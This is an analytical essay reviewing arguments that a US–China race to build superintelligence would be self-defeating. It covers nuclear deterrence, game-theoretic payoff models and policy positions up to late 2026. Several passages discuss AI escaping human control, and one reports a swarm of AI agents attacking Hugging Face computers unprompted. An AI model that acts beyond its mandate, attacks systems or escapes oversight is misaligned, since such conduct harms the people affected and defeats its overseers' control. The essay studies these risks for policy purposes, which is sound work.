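# Arguments that racing to build AGI for a decisive strategic advantage is self-defeating, and the assumptions behind them

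## The plan to build superintelligence first and what it is meant to win

Since 2024, some AI researchers, company executives and government advisers have argued that the United States and its allies should build superintelligent AI before China does. Their reasoning, the racing argument, is that the first state to have such a system could overpower all the others, and that no state can safely come second. Critics reply that the race would endanger the security and freedoms that its advocates want to protect.

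Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The racing argument is mostly about superintelligence, even when the people who make it write "AGI", because they expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better successors, and progress may become very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

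The usual term for what the race is meant to win is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. A state could win most of its wars, or sell most of the world's software, without having such a lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), an early and detailed case against the race, uses the narrower notion of decisive military advantage, which means enough military superiority to overcome every rival, including its nuclear deterrent.

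The mention of nuclear weapons is important to that definition. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat is credible only if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Governments therefore hide some of them in submarines or on mobile launchers. Strategists call this ability to strike back a second-strike capability, and it need not be large enough to win a war. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might well win an all-out conflict with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first, and each can tolerate being much weaker in other weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States included this reasoning in a joint statement in June 1990, which gave priority to "highly survivable systems" to remove the incentive for a first strike. An AI system that let one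 state find the other's hidden weapons, or shoot down all its missiles, would end this mutual deterrence.

### A decisive lead and an ordinary one

Most American policy has aimed for much less than this. According to Katzke and Futerman, the dominant view in US politics at the end of 2024 was that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China, which they treat as a separate goal from a race to superintelligence. A general advantage grows as firms, hospitals and armed forces adopt a technology, and rivals can adopt it too. Katzke and Futerman suggest that AGI might strengthen states mainly in this gradual way, in which case the country that invented it first would not necessarily gain much over the others.

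US policy has mixed the two goals for some years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed, over 2021 and 2022, to concern about China in particular. Washington then paired support for American companies pursuing AGI with an effort to slow China down, beginning with the sweeping export controls of October 2022. People who favour this combination may have either goal in mind when they talk about a "race". When the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) urges the United States to win "the race for global adoption", it means that foreign governments and firms should buy American chips, cloud services and models because they are good, plentiful and cheap. Even an outright win in that contest would not make China's missile submarines more vulnerable.

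A lead in AI can mean different things. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) points out that one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. He proposes asking what any supposed lead enables one side to do to the other, whether it survives countermeasures, and whether it outlasts the next model release. Advocates of the race have answered these questions with varying care.

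### The racing argument in 2024

The best-known version of the plan comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in June 2024. He launched it alongside an AGI investment fund he had founded after he was fired, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also wrote that superintelligence would be the country's "most important national defense project", a line quoted in Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

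Aschenbrenner makes the case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and set them to work on military technology. They might make a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and tank sights, and early stealth aircraft, none of which was miraculous. He argues that a lead of one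 to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage would hold against a nuclear-armed country. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably would. He suggests that superintelligent research might produce sensors that can locate the quietest submarines, tiny drones that can sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories that can turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what could slow progress, but he thinks it is clear that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

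He was equally sure that China would compete once its leaders grasped the stakes. In mid-2024 he rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. But over the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest training projects. He thought China could already make chips of a usable generation, and could steal the algorithms or even the finished model because security at American laboratories was so poor. He called a treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead might decide the outcome, and would be tempted to secretly break it and race ahead.

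Aschenbrenner most fears that a Chinese victory could be permanent. Coups and popular revolts could bring down past dictators, but he argues that they would not threaten a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he prefers democracies for their ability to experiment and correct their errors, rather than for having better values.

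His plan also allows for an outcome short of conquest. Once it is clear that the United States will win, the country would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety norms and a ban on proliferation. He wants a lead of about two years by then, partly because he thinks a comfortable lead would leave time to make the system safe. He is as alarmed by a close race as many of his critics are.

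Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman single out, and share the benefits with countries that joined its side. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Amodei presented this as a way to protect democracies, not to rule over other countries. Beijing and Moscow may find it hard to see the difference, because permanent superiority comes close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

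A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which could serve either a decisive advantage or an ordinary one. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, goes further and calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the free world would win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

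With differences of emphasis, the advocates share three premises:

1. The prize is decisive. If it were not, a state could come second, catch up and defend itself in the meantime, and a general technological lead would be a sufficient aim.

2. The rival will race anyway. If China would hold back when the United States did, an American race would create the danger that it is supposed to meet.

3. A victory by a democracy is better than a victory by an authoritarian state. Without this, an American would have a patriotic reason to prefer an American victory, but nobody else would have reason to help.

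Katzke and Futerman add a premise, which the advocates seldom spell out, that states are reasonably rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that did not understand this would have no motive to race. The premise applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, and much of the case against the race builds on that.

### Where the positions stood in late 2026

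The US government adopted the language of the race more readily than the plan to build superintelligence first. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. These measures are mostly aimed at a general lead in AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his dated forecasts, finds his narratives about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls ran counter to the security response he had expected.

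President Trump's statements sound closer to Aschenbrenner. He said in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he dismissed calls for the government to slow development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The administration acted more mildly. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how it kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less restricted AI chip, and held back from harsher measures against smuggling. The administration also had to weigh China's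 hold on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would decide everything would probably not make these compromises, so it seems safer to read "wins" as a claim about national power in general.

Amodei's position moved further. In May 2026 Anthropic was still saying, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that America and its allies mainly had to avoid squandering their advantage. On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Two developments had persuaded him. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging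 Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His remedy has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. According to The New Indian Express, he envisages four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

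This keeps much of the 2024 strategy. Amodei still warns that Chinese projects, if they led, would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", as quoted by Bauschard. He still wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", NDTV reports. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He predicts that with such measures America could "widen" its lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

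His intended use for the lead has changed. In his 2024 plan, the coalition would scale quickly and turn its lead into military superiority, perhaps permanently. In his 2026 plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. He also now treats China as a necessary partner in any global slowdown, and he sets the pace of the whole plan according to the possibility that the system will not obey its makers.

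Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models behind the American frontier by "several months or more", and KPBS notes that by some measures they are just as capable. A lead of several months would not cover a two-year delay. Making up the difference would require an agreement with China or controls that widen the gap, and China has so far narrowed the gap despite the controls. Amodei responds that the United States has not yet applied them well.

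In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, a model could not build its own successor without human involvement until after a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

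## How the argument that the race defeats itself is built

By late 2026 Amodei had come to share one of the critics' worries, that a hastily built system might not obey its makers. Many critics go further and call the race self-defeating. They use the term in three senses, and a government should respond differently to each.

A plan can destroy the conditions it needs to succeed. If an American superintelligence project frightens China into attacking data centres, the United States may never get the lead it wanted. Theft could have the same effect. Katzke and Futerman call a project self-defeating when its research leaks to the rival, who can then easily close the gap.

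Winning the race could also defeat its purpose. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*, argues that "success might still mean failure", because the few people who controlled the winning system could end the democracy they had set out to defend. The article compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. This history counts against building the bomb first only if the United States had a better option, since a Soviet monopoly would hardly have been safer.

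Finally, each side's best move may leave both sides worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A state in this position has no reason to stop without an agreement that changes the incentives, whereas a state does have one if its plan would ruin its own chances or win it something worthless. Katzke and Futerman rely on these last two reasons, and they deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma because they think each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

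### The Manhattan Trap as a series of premises

Katzke and Futerman do not argue that superintelligence would be decisive. They grant it, and try to show that anyone who believes it has strong reasons not to race. They call this an internal critique. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.

2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and know what superintelligence could do.

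3. From 1 and 2, a rival will see the project as a threat to its existence, and may attack it or steal from it before it succeeds.

4. From 1, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, because no army could stop it. It would also be more likely than otherwise, because a decisive lead probably requires capabilities to grow faster than developers can devise ways to control them.

5. From 1, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

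6. A race makes control and democratic oversight harder still, because it rewards speed and secrecy.

7. States that accept 1 and 2 should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as three successive barriers, all of which a state has to pass to win anything worth having. They also try to rule out ways a state might avoid war. A state might escape attack if its rivals didn't understand what it was building, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might try to hide the project, but foreign intelligence agencies can monitor electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or a rival might not attack because it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

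Some of these steps need more than the two granted premises. Losing control of an all-conquering system would be a disaster almost by definition, but whether it is likely depends on a separate claim about how fast such a system would have to improve. The step about concentrated power assumes that only a few people would be in charge, and that the state values something beyond its own survival, since a state that cared only about survival could accept a dictator. This objection therefore works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who want America to win because it is a democracy.

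Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they give an example in which a rational state races despite the danger. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that puts national survival first will go ahead, even though it is risking human extinction. Katzke and Futerman respond that both states would still be better off if neither built it, so each would stop if it believed that the other would, and their argument is about how to lower the 20%.

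### The chance of passing all three barriers

A state must pass the barriers in sequence, so it can be likely to pass each one and still have only about an even chance of passing them all. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has an 80% chance of avoiding a war, an 85% chance of keeping control if it avoids one, and a 75% chance of preserving its democracy if it keeps control. Its chance of passing all three barriers is then 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 51%.

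Whether the state would race is sensitive to the probabilities assumed. If it cares only about war and control, and has a 90% chance of passing each barrier, its chance of failure is 19%. That is just under the 20% chance in Katzke and Futerman's example that China would get there instead, so the state would still race. With the original figures for the same two barriers, the chance of failure is 32%, and the state would not race.

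Multiplying the figures works only if each one accounts for how the state passed the earlier barriers, because the ways of avoiding a war tend to make the other dangers worse. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rivals would notice a gradual lead long before it became decisive, and would have time to attack or steal. A sudden leap gives rivals less time, but also gives the developers less time to work out how to control the system. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but it also prevents public oversight. If the state avoided war by being fast and secret, the 85% and 75% might fall to, say, 60% and 50%, and the overall chance would drop to 24%. Other factors could raise the chance. Aschenbrenner hopes that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work, and a competent government might do better than average at all three barriers.

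*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds two complications. First, a lower risk of one danger can mean a higher risk of another. If AI systems turn out to be unlikely to seize power for themselves, catastrophic misuse by people may become more likely, presumably because obedient systems are more useful to a would-be dictator. Second, a state faces each danger more than once. It might keep control of its first superintelligent system and lose control of a later, more powerful one.

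### Four claims inside the racing argument

A person can reject the race without rejecting everything its advocates believe. Mateusz, who wrote *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) at Convergence Analysis, the research group that originally published Katzke and Futerman's report, separates four theses:

1. It is possible to develop an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.

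2. The United States can achieve this under current conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.

3. It would be good for the United States to be the first country with such an advantage, other things being equal.

4. Trying to build it is America's best bet for making its values prevail, even if rivals or allies react badly.

According to Mateusz, most discussion focuses on the last thesis and treats the others as background. That makes it easy to move from "this technology could exist" to "we should build it now". The last thesis is also a comparison between American strategies. An arms race could leave the United States stronger relative to China but worse off than if it had done something else. Mateusz quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish line.

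Katzke and Futerman grant that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage and that this goal is worth taking seriously, but they deny that racing for it is the best strategy. Their point about concentrated power also casts doubt on the benefits of American hegemony. Mateusz mainly doubts that the goal is achievable soon. Advocates of racing rely on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks nobody knows under what conditions one would start or where it would stop.

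He then asks what would happen if the United States raced for a decisive AI that it couldn't build. Progress might stall, or the two countries might advance more or less together and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and more destructive weapons. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover this case, since they assume that a decisive AI can be built.

### Critics who also dispute the premises

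Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to the racers: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it while competitors do not is decisive, national security depends on who develops it first, and some other actor is racing or likely to. They first accept all four in an internal critique that sets out the dangers, then dispute that AGI would be decisive and that anyone else is really racing.

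They use a table of payoffs to track the effect of each argument. Only the order of the numbers matters. At first, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers. This alone doesn't change what a state should do, since racing still has the higher payoff whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). If the rival holds back, restraint becomes as good as racing only when they cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, arguing that the winner may not get a decisive advantage. It becomes better when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation.

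On these numbers, the dangers of a race are not enough to make the case against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. That could change the conclusion, because if a mutual race were worse than holding back alone, a state would have reason to hold back even if its rival raced.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, begin by listing three dangers: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI. The first isn't among Katzke and Futerman's barriers. The list leaves out one of those barriers, concentrated power at home, though it comes up when Rendall et al. answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would allow time for safety. For that to work, they say, China would have to refrain from attacking,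 and then either accept American terms or be weak enough to overthrow without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Rendall and colleagues differ from *The Manhattan Trap* mainly over what governments understand. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive attack less likely, since few leaders would risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless, though a government might still take that risk if a rival's systems were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Dismissing superintelligence also makes policymakers more likely to neglect the danger of losing control of it.

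An internal critique needs little evidence, but a reader who rejects its premises can ignore it. The direct version can persuade someone who has no view on whether superintelligence would be decisive. But it has to show that each danger is substantial, and Rendall and colleagues concede that AGI's effects on international relations are very hard to predict.

### If the prize is decisive, and if it is not

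Together these works suggest a dilemma: if superintelligence would be decisive, racing for it is too dangerous, and if it would not be, there is little to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not even call the effort a race in the second case, because it would have no finish line, just as countries have no particular level of GDP to race to.

The obvious reply is to seek an advantage that is large but not decisive. Mateusz considers a United States that could defeat the whole BRICS bloc, which includes China and Russia, but only with sizeable losses. He asks what it would do with that advantage before China caught up. The United States did not launch a first strike on Moscow in the 1950s or on Pyongyang in the early 2000s. A cyberattack on Chinese AI projects might be more tempting, but Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China has more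 and better-trained technical staff than Iran. He concludes that if the United States would not use any of these options, racing to get them is pointless.

A lead in AGI can deter attacks and improve a country's bargaining position without any fighting, and it stops the rival from having the same lead. But these are the benefits of an ordinary technological advantage, and a government can pursue them without treating every month as critical or accepting extra risk to save time.

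Much depends on whether an AI that gives a smaller strategic advantage is also less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that a less powerful system would do less damage if it escaped, and could develop more gradually. If they are right, a partial advantage might be worth a modest race. Mateusz thinks an AI could take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being a reliable means for one country to reshape the world order. In that case, a state could take on much of the danger for only a small part of the advantage.

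*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and treats the prize and the danger as separate quantities. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, while the harm from losing control can be far greater than 1. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. In this model, a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

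Whether racing is the better choice depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser, as a simplified calculation with one invented number shows. Suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of eventually winning if both pause. If one races alone, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if catastrophe is avoided, the racer has an 80% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1, and the harm from catastrophe beyond the lost prize is measured on the same scale. If the loser gets nothing, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.68 minus 15% of that harm, so racing is better if the harm is below 1.2. If the loser gets 0.3, racing is better only if the harm is below 0.54. If the loser gets 0.7, racing is worse even if catastrophe does no harm beyond the lost prize.

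Roussel and colleagues find that moderate uncertainty about the technology favours a pause, because neither side can be sure of winning. But they also find conditions in which a race is the only stable outcome, particularly when the two sides are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than a catastrophe. A rival also may not know that an advantage is only partial. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead, and even unfounded fears of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis. A partial lead could therefore provoke the same reaction as a decisive one. It avoids the dilemma mainly for states that compete only in the ordinary way and can convince their rivals of this.

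### What the critics assume

One of the critics' own premises is that governments see the dangers of AGI as well as its potential advantages. Katzke and Futerman assume this, while Rendall and colleagues doubt it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments respond to the downsides they perceive, and that these perceived downsides are growing. Part of their evidence is polling, including a finding that 64% of Americans want superintelligence held back until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

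Another assumption is that a state's decision to race adds to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the opposite case. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the harm appears in every payoff and cancels out, leaving only the fear of coming second. This holds only if a state's own choice doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. But even if racing does raise that chance, only the increase counts against it. If China racing alone carried a 15% risk and both countries racing carried 20%, only the additional five percentage points would count against American participation.

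The critics must therefore also assume that the rival could still choose not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its opponent is certain to race whatever it does. They think no state is ever in that situation, because restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

The critics must also separate the dangers of racing from those of superintelligence itself. A slow, cooperative project could still produce a system that people fail to control, or that gives a few people too much power. Only the extra danger from haste, secrecy and hostility counts against racing in particular. The rest is a reason not to build superintelligence at all, or at least not until people know how to do it safely.

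Above all, the critics need a better alternative, because Mateusz's fourth thesis compares racing with other strategies, and anyone who denies it has to make the same comparison. Katzke and Futerman propose verified restraint, and Roussel and colleagues propose a moratorium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also concede that if states cannot agree to cooperate and AGI is decisive, racing looks like one of the few ways to protect their security. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state can, without any agreement, do safety research by itself and give the results to its rivals, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would make a race less dangerous, but it would not stop a rival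 that was determined to win.

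## What superintelligence would have to do to give a decisive advantage

Whether racing is better than the alternatives depends partly on what the winner would get. Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but they set two conditions for it. Superintelligence would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

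The two conditions are connected, because states can respond to most methods of disarming them if they have enough time. A navy that sees submarine detection improve over ten years can change how it hides its submarines, but it may not be able to if the same improvement takes six months.

### The standard that nuclear weapons set

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues in detail that AI will not overcome deterrence. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To reverse this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that completely disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence against whatever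 the enemy launches.

North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear arsenal can give. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not give a country much military advantage over a nuclear-armed enemy. He acknowledges that North Korea's deterrent is not purely nuclear, because Seoul is also vulnerable to a conventional missile barrage from the North.

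An attacker would therefore have to remove almost all of a rival's ability to retaliate. Destroying 90% of the rival's forces would be a major success in most kinds of war, but in a nuclear war it could leave enough warheads to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The case that superintelligence could find and destroy hidden weapons doesn't depend on the sensors and drones Aschenbrenner imagines. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask what the Allies could have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of one. A comparable AI workforce could try thousands of detection methods and combine faint traces from many kinds of sensor (sensor fusion).

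Goldstein and Salib still think it far from obvious that this would work. Churning seawater limits how much of a submarine's engine noise reaches a distant sensor, and better analysis can't recover noise that doesn't reach it. New sensors might pick up some other trace, but nobody knows whether a usable one exists.

Fearon puts more weight on how many things must go right at once. The attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of hardware that have never worked together in a real attack. If the enemy has ten submarines and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 60%. If the enemy also has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying all 60 is 55%.

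This calculation understates the chances of an attacker with a real breakthrough. If a new sensor made the whole ocean transparent, the chance of finding all ten submarines would be close to the chance that the sensor works at all. The attacker could check the sensor by tracking enemy submarines for months in peacetime, but could not rehearse the simultaneous strike. A system that finds submarines also may not help against weapons in a tunnel.

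The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. Such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so a good approximation might still be possible, but it may not be enough for an attacker unwilling to lose a single city. The political scientist Andrew Lim suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

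### Missile defence

A state that couldn't find all the enemy's weapons might try to shoot them down. Existing defences struggle because an interceptor can cost as much as the missile it is meant to stop, and an attacker can launch more missiles. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would overcome this if they made interceptors cheap and plentiful enough.

Fearon considers missile defence even harder than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and so can weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before they descend. Cheap decoys multiply the number of objects the defence has to track. The defender also couldn't count on hijacking a missile's communications, since the other side can program the target before launch and never contact the missile again.

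A state can also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Fearon asks why a government couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, when criminals smuggle huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Uncrewed submarines could wait near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. An AI might be able to detect all of these attempts, but it would have to find small, well-hidden objects across a whole country and its coastline.

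Goldstein and Salib suggest that, as the most extreme countermeasure, a weaker state could threaten to detonate a large hidden nuclear stockpile where it is stored, which might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence could not prevent this, since no missiles would be launched. But the threat would be hard to believe until the state was close to destruction, because carrying it out would also devastate its own people.

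Fearon mostly examines a first strike and missile defence separately, but an attacker could combine them. Suppose a state has 600 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and the attacker's missile defences stop 95% of the rest. On average, one or two warheads still get through. If both figures rise to 99%, only six warheads survive the attack, and there is a 94% chance that the defences stop all six. So the expected damage can fall a long way without either technology being perfect. Hidden or smuggled weapons are therefore especially valuable to the state under attack, since they could escape both the strike and the missile defences.

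### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker might stop the enemy from using its weapons without destroying them, by blocking launch orders, corrupting the computers that carry those orders, or damaging the weapons remotely. The political scientist Alex Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to outperform people in war. But he thinks an AI could be better at it than today's hackers and still be far from able to leave an enemy defenceless (Weisiger, 2025, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*).

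Nuclear forces are unusually hard to hack. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and Goldstein and Salib note that missiles can also run on very old technology. Governments already air-gap much of their nuclear command systems, meaning they keep them physically separate from other networks, and Fearon expects them to do this more thoroughly if AI makes the threat worse. Submarines and some mobile launchers still need to receive orders by radio or sound, so he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have.

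Weisiger says that even an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. That may be too strong, because Stuxnet reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on USB drives that people carried in. But its makers could wait, and they didn't need to disable every machine on the same day. An attacker that wants to prevent nuclear retaliation has to succeed everywhere at once and know that it has succeeded.

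A successful attack on communications would probably be temporary, so Fearon argues that the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. That requirement is less reassuring if the attacker is ready to strike at the same time, because a blackout of a few hours could be long enough for its missiles to arrive.

Attackers can also target the people who can order a launch. The US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, as far as the public knows, so killing the president with a drone could delay retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government that feared this might let more people order a launch. It might even build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. Either measure would make retaliation more certain, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more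 likely. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever wins the race.

Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that can brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, or the country's leaders. He adds that if this were possible, nuclear war might not be among the world's five biggest problems. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. That makes manipulation a more serious danger than it was when Fearon wrote, but persuading people more often than an expert does is very different from controlling all the officers of a missile force.

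### Whether people can judge what a superintelligence could do

All these objections come from people, who would be far less intelligent than the system they describe. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also argue that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Military planners in 1930 could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, since nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

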